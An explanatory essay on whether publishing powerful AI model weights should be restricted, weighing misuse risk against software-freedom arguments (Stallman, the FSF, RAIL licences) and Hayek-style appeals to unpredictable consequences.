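# Should the release of powerful AI code be restricted? Unpredictable consequences, software freedom and the risk of misuse

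## What is being released, and what would a restriction restrict?

The leading American AI companies mostly keep their best models on their own machines and sell access to them. Several Chinese companies and some American ones publish trained models for anyone to download, run and change. A few research groups also publish their training code and data. Governments have begun to ask whether some of these releases are too dangerous to allow, since a model that helps a programmer find bugs can also help an intruder exploit them.

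Opponents of restriction rely mainly on two arguments. The first is that nobody can foresee what people will do with published software, so nobody can identify the releases that should not happen. The second, made by free-software advocates, is that people have a right to control the programs they run. The main arguments for restriction are the risk of deliberate misuse, including catastrophic misuse, and the fact that nobody can take back a published file. People on both sides talk about "releasing the code" or "open source AI", but these phrases are ambiguous because an AI system has several parts, and a developer can publish some of them and keep the rest private.

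### The parts of an AI system

A language model such as the one behind ChatGPT consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that uses them to turn an input into an output. To produce the weights, the developer collects training data and runs training code on many chips. The code adjusts the weights a little at a time until the model's outputs fit the data. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a study from a Brussels think tank, describes the weights as the part that captures what the model has learned.

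The code that runs a model is of little use without the model's weights, and much of it is already public. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, publishes its flagship model, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models. The page includes a one-line command that starts the model in vLLM, a free program that also runs many other models. Someone who has the weights can run the model on private hardware or pay any company with enough hardware to host it. They can also fine-tune it, which means continuing the training on a small set of new examples to change how the model behaves.

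Training code helps someone who also has data and chips build a new model of the same kind. Documentation, usually a technical report, helps specialists understand the design and copy parts of it. Training data lets outsiders check what a model learned from. When the research institute Ai2 published its Olmo model with the full training data, researchers inserted new information into that data and observed what the model memorised and forgot. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) cites this as an experiment that would have been impossible with the weights alone.

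Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, in *Untangling AI Openness* (2026), use a longer list that also includes the computing hardware, the system prompt (standing instructions an operator gives the model before any user types), the operating records, the application built around the model and the people who do the work. The additions matter because someone who downloads a model's weights gets none of the monitoring and filtering that a company runs around its own service.

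### From source code to weights

Source code was what mattered in debates about releasing ordinary software, because anyone who has it can usually rebuild the program on a cheap computer, and can read and change every line. Someone with the training code for an AI model still needs the data and an enormous amount of computation to produce the model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates that training Kimi K2.5, a Moonshot model from January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Someone who downloads the finished weights doesn't have to repeat that computation.

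This is why policy has focused on the weights. Nobel and colleagues point out that the US government's most thorough study of the question, published in 2024, dealt almost entirely with the risks of releasing them, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan treats "open source" and "open weight" as equivalent. Nobel and colleagues think this is far too crude, because treating openness as all or nothing makes an outright ban look like one of only two choices. But equating openness with the release of weights is close to right for most people who might use or misuse a model, since the weights are what they need. It is wrong for a rival company or a state with its own data centres, which may gain more from a good training method than from any finished model.

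That also partly explains why developers who release weights still withhold their training code and methods. Competitors can use published methods to build their next model, whereas published weights give them one model that newer ones will overtake within months. Özcan and colleagues mention privacy as another reason to withhold data. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, a profile by the education company DeepLearning.AI, listed the training datasets and methods as undisclosed when Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026. Later that month, Moonshot published the weights, a technical report and parts of its infrastructure code, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*.

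Releasing a model's weights can also be good for the developer's business. According to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling K3 because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them. Once the weights were released, other companies could serve the model on their own machines.

### From closed service to open source

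At the closed end of the range are systems that outsiders cannot use at all. Next come services such as ChatGPT and Claude, where a customer sends a request over the internet and gets an answer back. The developer keeps the weights and can refuse a request, close an account or change the model overnight. (Intermediate arrangements, such as widening access in steps or giving vetted researchers deeper access through a controlled service, come up later.)

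Open-weight models are in the broad middle of the range. One example is Ergo, which Amazon (2026) announced on 1 December as "a fully open-weights model", a description that promises the weights but not the training data. Kimi K3.1 Pro is another, although it began as a closed service. Willison (2026) noted at the time, in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, that Moonshot had opened access to the model on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November. Moonshot met that deadline, so the model went from closed to open-weight within a fortnight.

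Releases that are neither fully open nor fully closed also differ in their licences. Anyone may download Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, but a company that sells access to models and takes in more than $20 million over twelve months must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using it commercially. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, credits Moonshot for calling the model "open weight" and never "open source".

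The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open source software, distinguishes open source AI from open weights. It defines open source AI as a system released under terms that grant the freedoms to use, study, modify and share it. To qualify, developers must publish the weights and training code, and either share the training data or explain in detail how they assembled it. Open weights alone meet only part of this definition. Users can run and fine-tune the model but cannot fully study it, because the reason for a particular output may lie in data that only the developer has seen.

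Very few well-known models meet the Initiative's requirements. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the account of the data that the Initiative requires. The Initiative judges that Olmo does qualify, and Mozilla also describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code. When a newspaper reports in 2026 that a company has "open-sourced" a powerful model, it almost always means that the company has published the weights.

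### Three kinds of restriction

People who argue about "restricting" AI may have any of three things in mind.

A developer can keep its own work private without anyone's permission, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with the models behind ChatGPT and Claude.

A developer can impose a use restriction by publishing files under a licence that forbids certain uses or users. The files are public, but downloaders legally promise to respect the licence's limits. Moonshot's clause about large hosting businesses is a commercial example, and Meta's ban on military use of its open-weight Llama models is a more political one.

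A state can forbid publication directly. In 2000 a US court barred a developer from publishing a program that defeated the encryption on DVDs. A law can also prevent publication indirectly. California's bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, did not explicitly ban open weights, but Nobel and colleagues argue that developers of the largest open-weight models could not have met its requirements for safety certification and control after release. Mozilla reports that the federal government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

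An argument against one of these restrictions can leave the others untouched, or even strengthen them. People who argue that restrictions on AI models are unenforceable usually cite the Llama licence. Özcan and colleagues recount that the models allegedly ended up in Chinese military use despite the licence's explicit prohibition. This is decent evidence against relying on licence terms, since Meta can't see what happens on other people's computers, but it isn't evidence against withholding the models. If Meta had kept the weights, there would have been no downloaded copy to misuse, short of theft, so anyone worried by the Llama episode has a reason to favour withholding.

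The episode also doesn't settle much about whether state bans work, which needs separate evidence. A ban applies to publishers, who are few and easy to find, but it is weakest against publishers in other countries.

The same applies to objections of principle. Someone can consistently hold that no government should ever forbid the publication of software and that OpenAI may keep its weights private.

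### Why nobody can recall a release

Weights are files, and perfect copies of files cost almost nothing. On 27 July 2026, the day Moonshot published Kimi K3, seven providers were already offering it through OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models. If Moonshot had deleted the files from Hugging Face that evening, the other copies would still have worked. Withdrawing the licence would have made things difficult for honest businesses without affecting anyone who was already ignoring it.

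Ordinary software has the same property, but its developers have a partial remedy. When they find a dangerous flaw in a published program, they issue a corrected version, and most users install it because the flaw threatens them. With an open-weight model, the danger is often that the user will harm other people. A person who has fine-tuned a model to remove its refusals has no reason to download a version that restores them. Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models come with "no undo button", and that even well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safety training when they adapt it.

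Any precaution therefore has to come before publication. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that Moonshot says it cut hacking data before releasing the weights of K3.1 Pro. A company that runs a closed service can wait to respond until the first sign of abuse.

A model's size offers limited protection. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (individual weights) and takes up 1.56 terabytes, far too much for a home computer. But anyone can rent time on a larger machine, and smaller models catch up. In August 2025 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reported that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best AI systems within a year.

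### How far open models trail closed ones

As of 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model is about three months behind the best closed ones, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). The lag is the number of days since a publicly available closed model first matched or exceeded the open model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a common scale for comparing models over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

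A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. It was 64 days when the K3.1 Pro weights came out on 4 November. Other estimates for general ability are similar. Epoch AI put the average at around three months in October 2025 and at four months for January to May 2026.

Cybersecurity is the AI ability that worries governments most at present, and estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones are somewhat longer there. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated that lag for the top open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, had estimated a lag of four to seven months for the previous version, GLM-5.2, down from six to ten months for earlier open models. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, found that GLM-5.2,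 released in June, matched a closed model from December 2025 overall but one from February 2026 on cyber tasks, which would make its lag shorter on cyber than overall. So it is not clear that open models are especially weak at hacking.

A better reason to distrust the three-month figure is that the gap depends on who has seen the test questions. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Amazon published a comparison with the same pattern. In the table below, DeepSWE is a public programming test, and the other two are Amazon's internal tests. The numbers are percentages of tasks solved at the first attempt.

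| Test | Ergo (open) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | Claude Fable 5.2 (closed) | GPT-6 Astra (closed) | GPT-5.5 (closed, April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 74.2 | 77.9 | 75.2 | 71.2 | 69.2 |
| AI SWE | 65.4 | 58.6 | 78.7 | 80.8 | 55.3 |
| Ultra Long Horizon | 20.5 | 13.1 | 72.6 | 44.9 | 7.3 |

Amazon has an obvious interest in showing Ergo ahead of Kimi on tests that Amazon designed. It has no such interest in showing closed models so far ahead, so that part of the table is more believable. The open models have caught up on the public test, but Fable 5.2 solves more than three times as many very long tasks as Ergo.

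In the last column, however, both open models beat GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released only in April. Closed models improved so quickly on long tasks during 2026 that a lag of well under a year means a very large difference in what the models can do. All these comparisons use closed models that the public can buy. Raschka notes that the companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, in which case the gap between open models and the best existing models is larger than any of these figures.

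## What does software freedom require, and does it apply to AI?

Free software is software that its users control. "Free" refers to liberty, not price. A program can cost nothing and still be proprietary, meaning its developer decides what users may do with it. Richard Stallman, an American programmer, began campaigning for free software in 1983, when he announced a project to write a free operating system called GNU. He later founded the Free Software Foundation (FSF).

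Stallman, in *Free Software Is Even More Important Now*, defines free software by four freedoms, numbered from zero:

- Freedom 0: to run the program as one wishes, for any purpose.
- Freedom 1: to study the source code and change it.
- Freedom 2: to make and distribute exact copies.
- Freedom 3: to make and distribute copies of one's modified versions.

Freedoms 0 and 1 give each user control over a program. Freedoms 2 and 3 let users control it as a group, so someone who can't program can still benefit from other people's fixes. Stallman calls a program unjust if any of the four is missing.

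The moral claim behind the list is that people who run their lives through programs are only free if they control those programs. Otherwise the developer has power over them. Stallman thinks this power is wrong in itself and also corrupts the people who have it. As evidence of the corruption, he cites a GNU directory of around 600 malicious functions in proprietary software and mentions a back door in Amazon's Kindle that can erase books. But the claim that the power is wrong in itself doesn't depend on any record of abuse, and showing that free software sometimes does harm doesn't refute it. A critic would have to argue that other people's safety matters more than the user's control.

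It isn't obvious how this applies to a model's weights, which are neither source code nor an ordinary program. A correspondent on a GNU mailing list asked whether models are "just data" or more like object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Stallman (2023) replied that the question wasn't crucial, and that models ought to carry a free licence because they are part of the control over a system's behaviour. This seems right if control is what matters, since the weights determine most of what a language model does.

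### The case against use restrictions

Some developers want licences that forbid harmful uses. Stallman argues in *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them* that such licences would fail, and would be wrong even if they worked. He had ordinary programs in mind, such as text editors and compilers, and some parts of his argument apply to powerful AI better than others.

Stallman's argument about enforcement applies well to AI. Free software licences rely on copyright, and he doubts that copyright can or should govern what people do with a program, any more than it should govern what readers do with the information in a book. Even a valid condition needs a court to enforce it. A condition against torture would fail because torturers usually work for states, and US courts have dismissed torture victims' lawsuits on grounds of national security. A condition against fraud would be unnecessary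 where fraud is already a crime. The legal basis for such conditions is no firmer for AI models. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), who favour use restrictions in *Position*, accept that it is uncertain how copyright rules apply to AI systems.

But Stallman leaves the fraudster to the criminal law, which mostly acts after the event. That is tolerable for fraud, but much less reassuring if one user might kill thousands of people, because prosecuting the culprit wouldn't undo the harm. Even if licences are a poor safeguard, the criminal law may not be enough either.

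People also disagree about which uses are wrong. Stallman considers possible bans on animal experiments, drawings of Muhammad, stem-cell research and unauthorised copying of music, and thinks all four activities legitimate. He isn't a pacifist either, and has encouraged armies to adopt free software so that they can check it for back doors. Disagreement about military and police uses of AI is just as real, but hardly anyone defends using a model to start a pandemic. So this objection is strong against a long list of forbidden uses and weak against a short list of catastrophes. (Even the short list would be hard to word, since people who defend computer networks study many of the same techniques as people who attack them.)

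The practical objection is that conflicting terms would make combined systems unusable. An operating system has hundreds of components, and if each had its own forbidden uses, a user would have to check them all before every task. Stallman expects that most people would give up and switch to proprietary systems. This is less of a problem for AI, because an application often relies on one or a few models, and its developer can replace a model whose terms are inconvenient. It becomes more of a problem when developers build models from other people's models and datasets, because each of these can have its own terms.

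Stallman would object even to restrictions that worked, because he thinks developers should not have such power over what users do. He compares software to pens, whose makers should not control what customers write, even though some people will write horrible things, including orders to torture a dissident.

The comparison with a pen becomes weaker as models become more capable. A pen adds nothing to what the writer knows, but a model that can find an unknown flaw in a bank's software and write the code to exploit it supplies a skill the user may lack. The power that worries Stallman also grows, because a company whose model does much of its customers' thinking has more control over them than any maker of pens or text editors. Greater capability therefore increases both the risk of misuse and developers' power over users, and the essay offers no way to weigh one against the other.

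### What developers may withhold

Stallman allows developers to influence what people do with their software by choosing which functions to build. They need not write a feature that would mainly serve activities they disapprove of. Moonshot's decision to cut hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro fits this rule, and freedom 1 entitles users who want the missing ability to try to train it back in. A technique that made such retraining impossible would be harder to defend, since it would limit how people change their own copies.

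Software freedom also allows developers to publish nothing. Stallman writes that choosing not to distribute a program "does not mistreat anyone". He thinks the developer misses a chance to do good, but that this is different from doing wrong. His slogan that all software must be free requires only that any copy distributed come with the four freedoms.

By this standard, a company that trains a dangerous model and uses it only in its own offices wrongs nobody, but if it publishes the model with a clause against bioterrorism, it wrongs everyone who downloads it. This ranking will look odd to anyone who worries mainly about misuse. It is consistent because the wrong in question is power over users, and a program used only inside the company has no outside users.

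Most closed models do have outside users, and here Stallman is much less lenient. He uses the term "service as a software substitute" (SaaSS) for doing one's own computing on someone else's server, and considers it as unjust as proprietary software. His example is a translation website, where the operator controls the translation and holds the user's data. In Hall's *The FOSS Force Interview With Richard Stallman*, he applies the same judgement to large language models, most of which people can use only as online services under the developer's total control.

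So OpenAI and Anthropic can't claim the exemption for private programs. By Stallman's standard in the interview, they are at fault for selling access while keeping the weights to themselves. Many people concerned about misuse consider this arrangement the sensible compromise, because the company can watch for abuse and close accounts. Under these principles, a developer with a dangerous model can avoid blame only by keeping it entirely private or giving it away with all four freedoms.

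### What this implies about a state ban

Neither of Stallman's essays discusses a law against publishing software. If a state allowed only the company that trained a new model to use it, the four freedoms would hardly apply, since nobody else would have a copy or an account. The company would lose the chance to share its work, though it never had a duty to do so.

A ban on open weights alone, by contrast, would let companies go on selling access and leave SaaSS as the only lawful way for outsiders to use the affected models. Anyone who accepts Stallman's principles should object to that. On his view, governments should object too, because public agencies have a duty to keep control of the computing they do for the people. Extending the ban to models already in circulation would also take freedoms 2 and 3 away from people who have copies.

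Laws against harmful uses raise no such difficulty. Stallman calls the American law against fraud right and proper, and says that a free licence gives a fraudster no protection. He could consistently support heavy penalties for using a model to build a weapon. (Whether code is protected speech is a separate, legal question.)

The FSF commented on a related proposal in September 2026, after California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered a study of whether to require an emergency shutoff, or "kill switch", in frontier models. Greg Farough, the FSF's campaigns manager, objected to letting the companies that provide the models control the switch, though not to the switch itself. He also didn't trust even a well-intentioned independent organisation to verify it. *The FSF's Warning on AI Kill Switches* (Hall, 2026) takes this to imply that only the person using the software should be able to trigger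 the switch. Such a switch could protect users from a malfunctioning system, but it wouldn't stop a user who intends harm. Farough's distrust of central control would presumably extend to an official who decided which models people may publish.

### Responsible AI Licences

Many developers have wanted an option between publishing a model without conditions and keeping it to themselves. Responsible AI Licences (RAIL), which researchers proposed in 2018, let people download and modify a model but forbid certain uses. The language model BLOOM and the image generator Stable Diffusion came with such terms, and Meta's Llama models have similar ones.

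*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) describes a website that assembles RAIL licences from 25 clauses, ten of them compulsory. The compulsory clauses forbid, among other things, discrimination, predicting that a particular person will commit a crime, deceiving the public with false information, imitating someone's voice or appearance without consent, unaccredited medical advice, and weaponry or warfare. A clause against malware is optional, and only 19% of the roughly 300 licences people generated included it. The list seems to reflect earlier worries about AI, mostly bias and disinformation, and fits poorly with the present concern about cyberattacks.

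RAIL licences are common but not dominant. McDuff and colleagues found RAIL terms on 12.1% of about 650,000 licensed models on Hugging Face, and ordinary open source licences on 61.5%. They describe adoption as increasing, and the number of models with RAIL terms has risen, but the share seems to have fallen. In January 2024, according to their earlier paper, 41,700 of roughly 174,000 licensed models, or 24%, had RAIL licences. Part of the fall may come from differences in how the studies sorted licences. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, used a broader category of machine-learning licences and found them on 19% of licensed models in April 2025.

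McDuff and colleagues defend the licences by pointing out that many research teams can't afford custom legal agreements, so in practice they previously had to release everything without restrictions or release nothing. Legislation is slow, and general laws deal badly with the weaknesses of particular models. For example, an error-prone translation model is harmless for leisure but dangerous for medical documents, and its developer is well placed to say so. Courts can order violators to stop using a model and award damages. McDuff and colleagues expect the terms to deter misuse even without aggressive enforcement, because corporations employ lawyers to make sure they comply. This is plausible, but companies with compliance departments are not the users most likely to attempt something catastrophic.

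In April 2026 the FSF's licensing and compliance manager declared RAIL nonfree and unethical, in a statement quoted at length in Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses*. The FSF repeats the objection to limits on use and also complains that RAIL doesn't require developers to provide the training inputs and settings, trained model and source code that users need for control. A company could therefore advertise its ethics while keeping its power over users.

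The FSF would rather see public support for freedom-respecting tools and wider use of strong copyleft licences, which oblige anyone who distributes a modified version to pass on the same freedoms. Copyleft does impose restrictions, as some Slashdot readers replied, but they mainly apply to people who distribute the software or offer it to others, and they don't limit what the program may be used for. A more serious weakness is that copyleft doesn't stop malicious users. The FSF expects more free software to lead people to collaborate on tools that don't pose moral dangers. Most people may well do that, but the worry about powerful models is about the few who won't.

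Lawyers also have doubts about RAIL. In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, Mitchell (2023) wondered how far one version of the licence was meant to stop unethical uses and how far it merely expressed concern about them. In *Where is the rule that makes vague license rules legal no-ops?*, Mitchell (2023) challenged the idea that vague ethical terms have no legal force, although he had also noticed gaps in RAIL's enforcement mechanisms.

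The best evidence on what happens to the terms in practice comes from Jewitt and colleagues, who traced popular Hugging Face models into 136,375 code repositories on GitHub. Projects that used a model with a machine-learning licence kept that type of licence 0.4% of the time. They estimate that 35.5% of all links between a model and a project violated the model's licence. In 85% of those violations, the project replaced a machine-learning licence with a permissive one, which imposes almost no conditions. These developers seem to have kept the models and ignored the terms, rather than moving to proprietary software as Stallman had expected people to do when terms were awkward.

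However, these numbers measure compliance in paperwork, and a project can omit the clause against warfare without having anything to do with weapons. The violation rate also depends on how one reads the licences. Jewitt and colleagues assume that an application must carry the model's original terms. The rate dropped to 3.2% when they applied a European Union compatibility table that leaves out machine-learning licences.

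Neglect of licence terms is widespread. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that only 7 of 462 permissively licensed releases from prominent organisations on Hugging Face included both the licence text and the copyright notice. Permissive licences require little else. None of Google's 116 releases or Meta's 133 included both.

*Machine Learning in the Wild* (2026) reports that 25 of 45 open source projects in fields that EU law treats as high-risk appeared to use a model in ways its terms forbid, for example by automating decisions in healthcare or finance. All of those models were proprietary, mainly because the open-weight models rarely came with terms that a project could break. So terms alone don't prevent prohibited uses of closed services either, although the operators can at least cut off a customer.

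None of these studies measures how often people use RAIL-licensed models for purposes the licences forbid, so for now the deterrent effect is an assumption. McDuff and colleagues want tools to track such use, and warn that cynicism about the licences may grow without them.

### The demand for training data

The FSF's position, as quoted by FOSS Force, is that a machine-learning application is free only if all the training data and the scripts for processing it respect the four freedoms, so weights under a free licence would not be enough. In slides from a 2025 talk, the FSF adds that users should be able to retrain a model from scratch as well as add to its training.

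The FSF makes a partial exception for developers who have a good moral reason to withhold data, such as the privacy of medical records. It would still call the application nonfree, but using it might be excusable. In *FSF announced basics of free ML Application definition*, a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum, a defender of the Initiative replied that this brings the FSF close to the Initiative's definition, which accepts a detailed description of the data in place of the data. On this reading, both organisations agree that training data isn't source code in the usual sense.

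A 2025 proposal to Debian, a volunteer project that maintains a free operating system, rests on the opposite view, that training data is a model's source code. It compares training a model to compiling the text editor Emacs. A compiler turns the Emacs source code into a program that runs, and training software turns data into a model. People can adjust the model by fine-tuning it, but that isn't enough to redesign its architecture or to change how it divides text into pieces, which may be necessary to add a language. Without the data, outsiders also can't check whether the developer trained on legally obtained material, and only the original developer can repair a security flaw or a bias at its source.

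The analogy is convincing for studying a model but less so for modifying one. A programmer can change a line of Emacs and rebuild it on a laptop, but rebuilding a large model takes a data centre. Weights are also easier to alter directly than a compiled program. A developer who publishes weights gives users much of freedom 1, though not all of it.

TagTeam's *FSF Requests Anthropic to Release AI Models Under Free License* (2026) summarises a request the FSF made after a copyright lawsuit against Anthropic. The FSF said the training data included one of its own works, a biography of Stallman whose licence requires derivative works to remain free. It urged Anthropic and other developers to give users their models, training configurations and source code. The request goes beyond the rule that nobody has to distribute a program. It relies on the copyleft principle that people who build on a free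 work must give others the same freedom, and on the contested assumption that a model is a derivative of the books in its training data.

The models at the centre of the restriction debate aren't free software by the FSF's standard. Kimi K3 fails because its training data is undisclosed and because Moonshot's clause about large hosting companies limits freedom 0. Stallman told Hall in 2026 that he had heard of one language model that seemed to qualify, if the claims about it were true. So a ban on publishing the most capable weights would currently block few releases that the FSF regards as free.

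Most open-weight releases omit the training data, which may be the part most useful for scrutiny, while supplying the weights, which are the part most useful for misuse.

### Who can use these freedoms?

Few people could exercise the four freedoms on a frontier model even if they had every file. Kimi K3 won't fit on a home computer, and almost no one could retrain it. One chip performing a quadrillion operations a second would need more than 180 years to do the computation that Epoch AI estimates went into training the smaller Kimi K2.5.

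Kelkar argues in *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot from the history* that the same thing happened with ordinary software. In the early decades of computing, the main users were laboratories and other organisations that wrote or modified their own programs, so access to source code gave users control. Bell Labs licensed its Unix operating system cheaply to universities, whose programmers reworked it. The free software movement later hoped to free computer users in general, but Kelkar thinks open source ended up freeing developers. He doesn't regard this as a betrayal, since the world changed around the movement. But he thinks advocates of open weights share methods while having different goals, and must decide whom they want to free.

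One reply is that users don't have to do the work themselves. Stallman included freedoms 2 and 3 so that groups could control software together, and a person who will never fine-tune a model can still download someone else's improved version. The Debian proposal adds that a definition of freedom shouldn't exclude expert users for being a minority, since they are the ones who can maintain and improve a model at a fundamental level. Hospitals, universities and governments can also afford hardware that individuals can't. Individuals may not have to wait long to run similarly capable models at home, if models that fit on a home graphics card keep catching up with frontier models within a year.

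These replies work well for small models and large institutions, but less well for an ordinary person who wants the best open model today and has to use it through a hosting company. Stallman told Hall that computing on someone else's server subjugates the user even when the server runs a free program, because the user can't modify that copy. By that standard, most users of a fully free frontier model would still lack software freedom.

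A less strict advocate could answer that having seven companies offer a model instead of one matters a great deal, because a customer who dislikes one host can move to another and keep the same model. That is probably a better defence of open weights than Stallman's, at least for people without a data centre. But it is an argument for competition rather than software freedom, and its strength depends on how much good the competition does and how much harm comes with it.

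## Why would unpredictable consequences count against restriction?

People who reject Stallman's principles may still oppose restriction because they think nobody knows enough to restrict the right things. Thousands of strangers use a published model for their own purposes, and neither its developer nor a regulator can predict all their uses.

This argument has no founding text. People usually state part of it and take the rest for granted, so the version below is a reconstruction:

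1. Nobody can foresee most of what people will do with the source code or weights of a powerful AI system once they are public.
2. So nobody can know beforehand whether a particular release will do more harm than good.
3. Nobody should stop a release without knowing that it would do more harm than good.
4. So nobody should stop the release of powerful AI systems.

Premise 1 appeared in a magazine commentary in June 2023. Hvilshøj (2023), in *Why we can’t open-source a solution to A.I.’s ethical issues*, wrote that developers can no more predict every use of machine learning than the mathematicians at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, could have predicted every use of computers. He was arguing against licences with ethical conditions, and he didn't go on to the conclusion. He wanted governments to test AI systems before release, as they test medicines, and wanted developers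 to disclose potentially harmful applications in advance. (It isn't clear how developers could do that if the uses are so hard to predict.)

The link between ignorance and freedom comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who was writing about whole societies. Premise 3 resembles a position that Ben Brooks, a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, defended in 2025, though he accepts some restrictions. The reconstruction is therefore broader than any position these three writers defend.

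The step from 1 to 2 is weaker than it looks. An insurer can't predict which houses will burn down next year but can estimate the total damage. There is much less experience with a new kind of model, but foreseeing a single use may be enough if that use is sufficiently harmful. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) gives the example of a model with expert-level knowledge of virology, which could let people without training engineer a catastrophic weapon. A test before release might reveal that ability even if nobody could predict how else people would use the model.

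People who appeal to unpredictability may mean any of four things:

- The effects of a release are so uncertain that nobody can justify a ban.
- Freedom is valuable mainly because of uses nobody foresees, so a judgement based on foreseeable uses leaves out most of the benefit.
- Regulators see the harms of the releases they allow, but never the benefits of the releases they forbid.
- Restriction has unforeseen effects of its own, such as moving development abroad or underground.

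### Uncertainty alone

The argument that nobody knows enough to justify a ban can also be made against release. In *Where we are right now on open source and potential AI risk*, Marcus points out that nobody knows for sure that open source AI has no serious consequences, and concludes that companies should be more patient about releasing it. If premise 3 said that nobody should *make* a release without knowing that it would do more good than harm, the same uncertainty would rule out every release.

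Suppose that releasing a model has foreseeable benefits of 40 units and foreseeable harms of 50, and that withholding it has a value of 0. Counting only foreseeable effects, the release has a value of −10. But it will also have effects that nobody foresees, so its overall value depends on what those effects are worth on average.

| Average unforeseen effect | Expected value of release | Better choice |
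|---|---|---|
| −30 | −40 | Restrict |
| 0 | −10 | Restrict |
| +30 | +20 | Release |

If the unforeseen effects average zero, they don't change the comparison, however large the individual surprises are, and restriction is better by 10. If they average +30, release is better by 20, and if they average −30, restriction is better by 40. Suppose instead there is one surprise, worth either +30 or −30. Release is then better on average only if the good surprise is more than twice as likely as the bad one.

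So unpredictability alone decides nothing. The argument needs a further premise about which way surprises tend to fall. (Averages aren't the only thing that matters if some losses are catastrophic or if waiting would teach us something, which is the subject of the next section.)

The example starts from a negative score because that is the hard case for opponents of restriction. If the foreseeable benefits were 50 and the harms 40, they wouldn't need to mention unpredictable consequences, and supporters of restriction would have to show that such consequences tend to be bad.

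### The value of uses nobody foresees

In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), Hayek argues that the case for individual freedom rests mainly on everyone's ignorance, including that of the wisest rulers. If we knew how people would use their freedom, we could permit the good uses and forbid the rest. Since we don't, we have to let people try things, and a freedom that only one person in a million uses may matter most to everybody else. So freedom can't be limited to cases where we already know it will do good. Hayek also says that frequent abuse of freedom is no argument against it.

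But he doesn't derive this from ignorance alone. He says his faith in freedom rests on the belief that it will "release more forces for the good than for the bad". In the terms of the example, he thinks the unforeseen effects are positive on average.

Hayek's reason is that people copy those who have been more successful, so good discoveries spread and failures mostly don't. A thousand experiments can have a good overall result even if most fail, provided each failure stays small and each success reaches everyone. He says only that a net gain is highly probable, and he admits that "serious failure or relapse even for the majority" is possible.

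Zittrain (2008), in *The Generative Pattern*, a chapter of his book on the future of the internet, applied similar reasoning to computers. He calls a system generative if it can produce unanticipated change through unfiltered contributions from many kinds of people. Five properties make a system more generative:

- It makes difficult jobs easier.
- People can adapt it to many tasks.
- People can learn to use it easily.
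- People can get hold of it easily.
- People can pass on their improvements to others, including non-experts.

An open-weight model does well on most of Zittrain's criteria for a generative technology. It helps with a very wide range of tasks, anyone who can write a sentence can use it, and anyone who fine-tunes it can upload the result. But Zittrain's theory is a poor argument for open weights in particular. He counts Microsoft Windows as generative even though its source code is secret, because outsiders can write almost any program to run on it. By the same standard, a closed model is at least partly generative if customers can build their own products on it. However, they can't use it in ways the operator forbids, or keep a version the operator has withdrawn. The extra unforeseen benefit of releasing weights comes from uses that need this control, and is smaller than the benefit of AI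 as a whole.

Generativity also provides no way to decide where to draw a line. The Internet Governance Project's *Zittrain's Future of the Internet Reviewed* (2008) praised Zittrain's account of the dilemma but found generativity too ill-defined to serve as a guiding principle. Zittrain writes that generative technologies "need not produce forward progress". They produce change, which may or may not be good.

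### Benefits that regulators never see

Hayek's *Principles or Expediency?* (1971) states the worry about hidden benefits most clearly. He argues that the value of freedom lies in the unforeseen actions it allows, so "we will rarely know what we lose through a particular restriction". A regulator who considers each restriction separately will weigh a definite gain against the possible loss of something unknown. The gain will nearly always look better, so over time the regulator will restrict far too much.

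Zittrain describes a case where the lost benefits later became visible. The American telephone monopoly AT&T at first barred other companies' devices from its network. After the law forced it to allow them, Americans got new kinds of telephone, answering machines and, most importantly, the modem, which let computers exchange data over telephone lines. Before then, nobody could have complained about the lack of online services, because they had not yet been invented.

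Open-weight models probably have benefits of this sort too. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* mentions a start-up founder whose personal AI bill fell from $800 a month to nothing, and Lindy, an AI assistant company that replaced a closed Claude model with an open one from DeepSeek to save money. If the government had forbidden those models, officials would never have heard of either saving.

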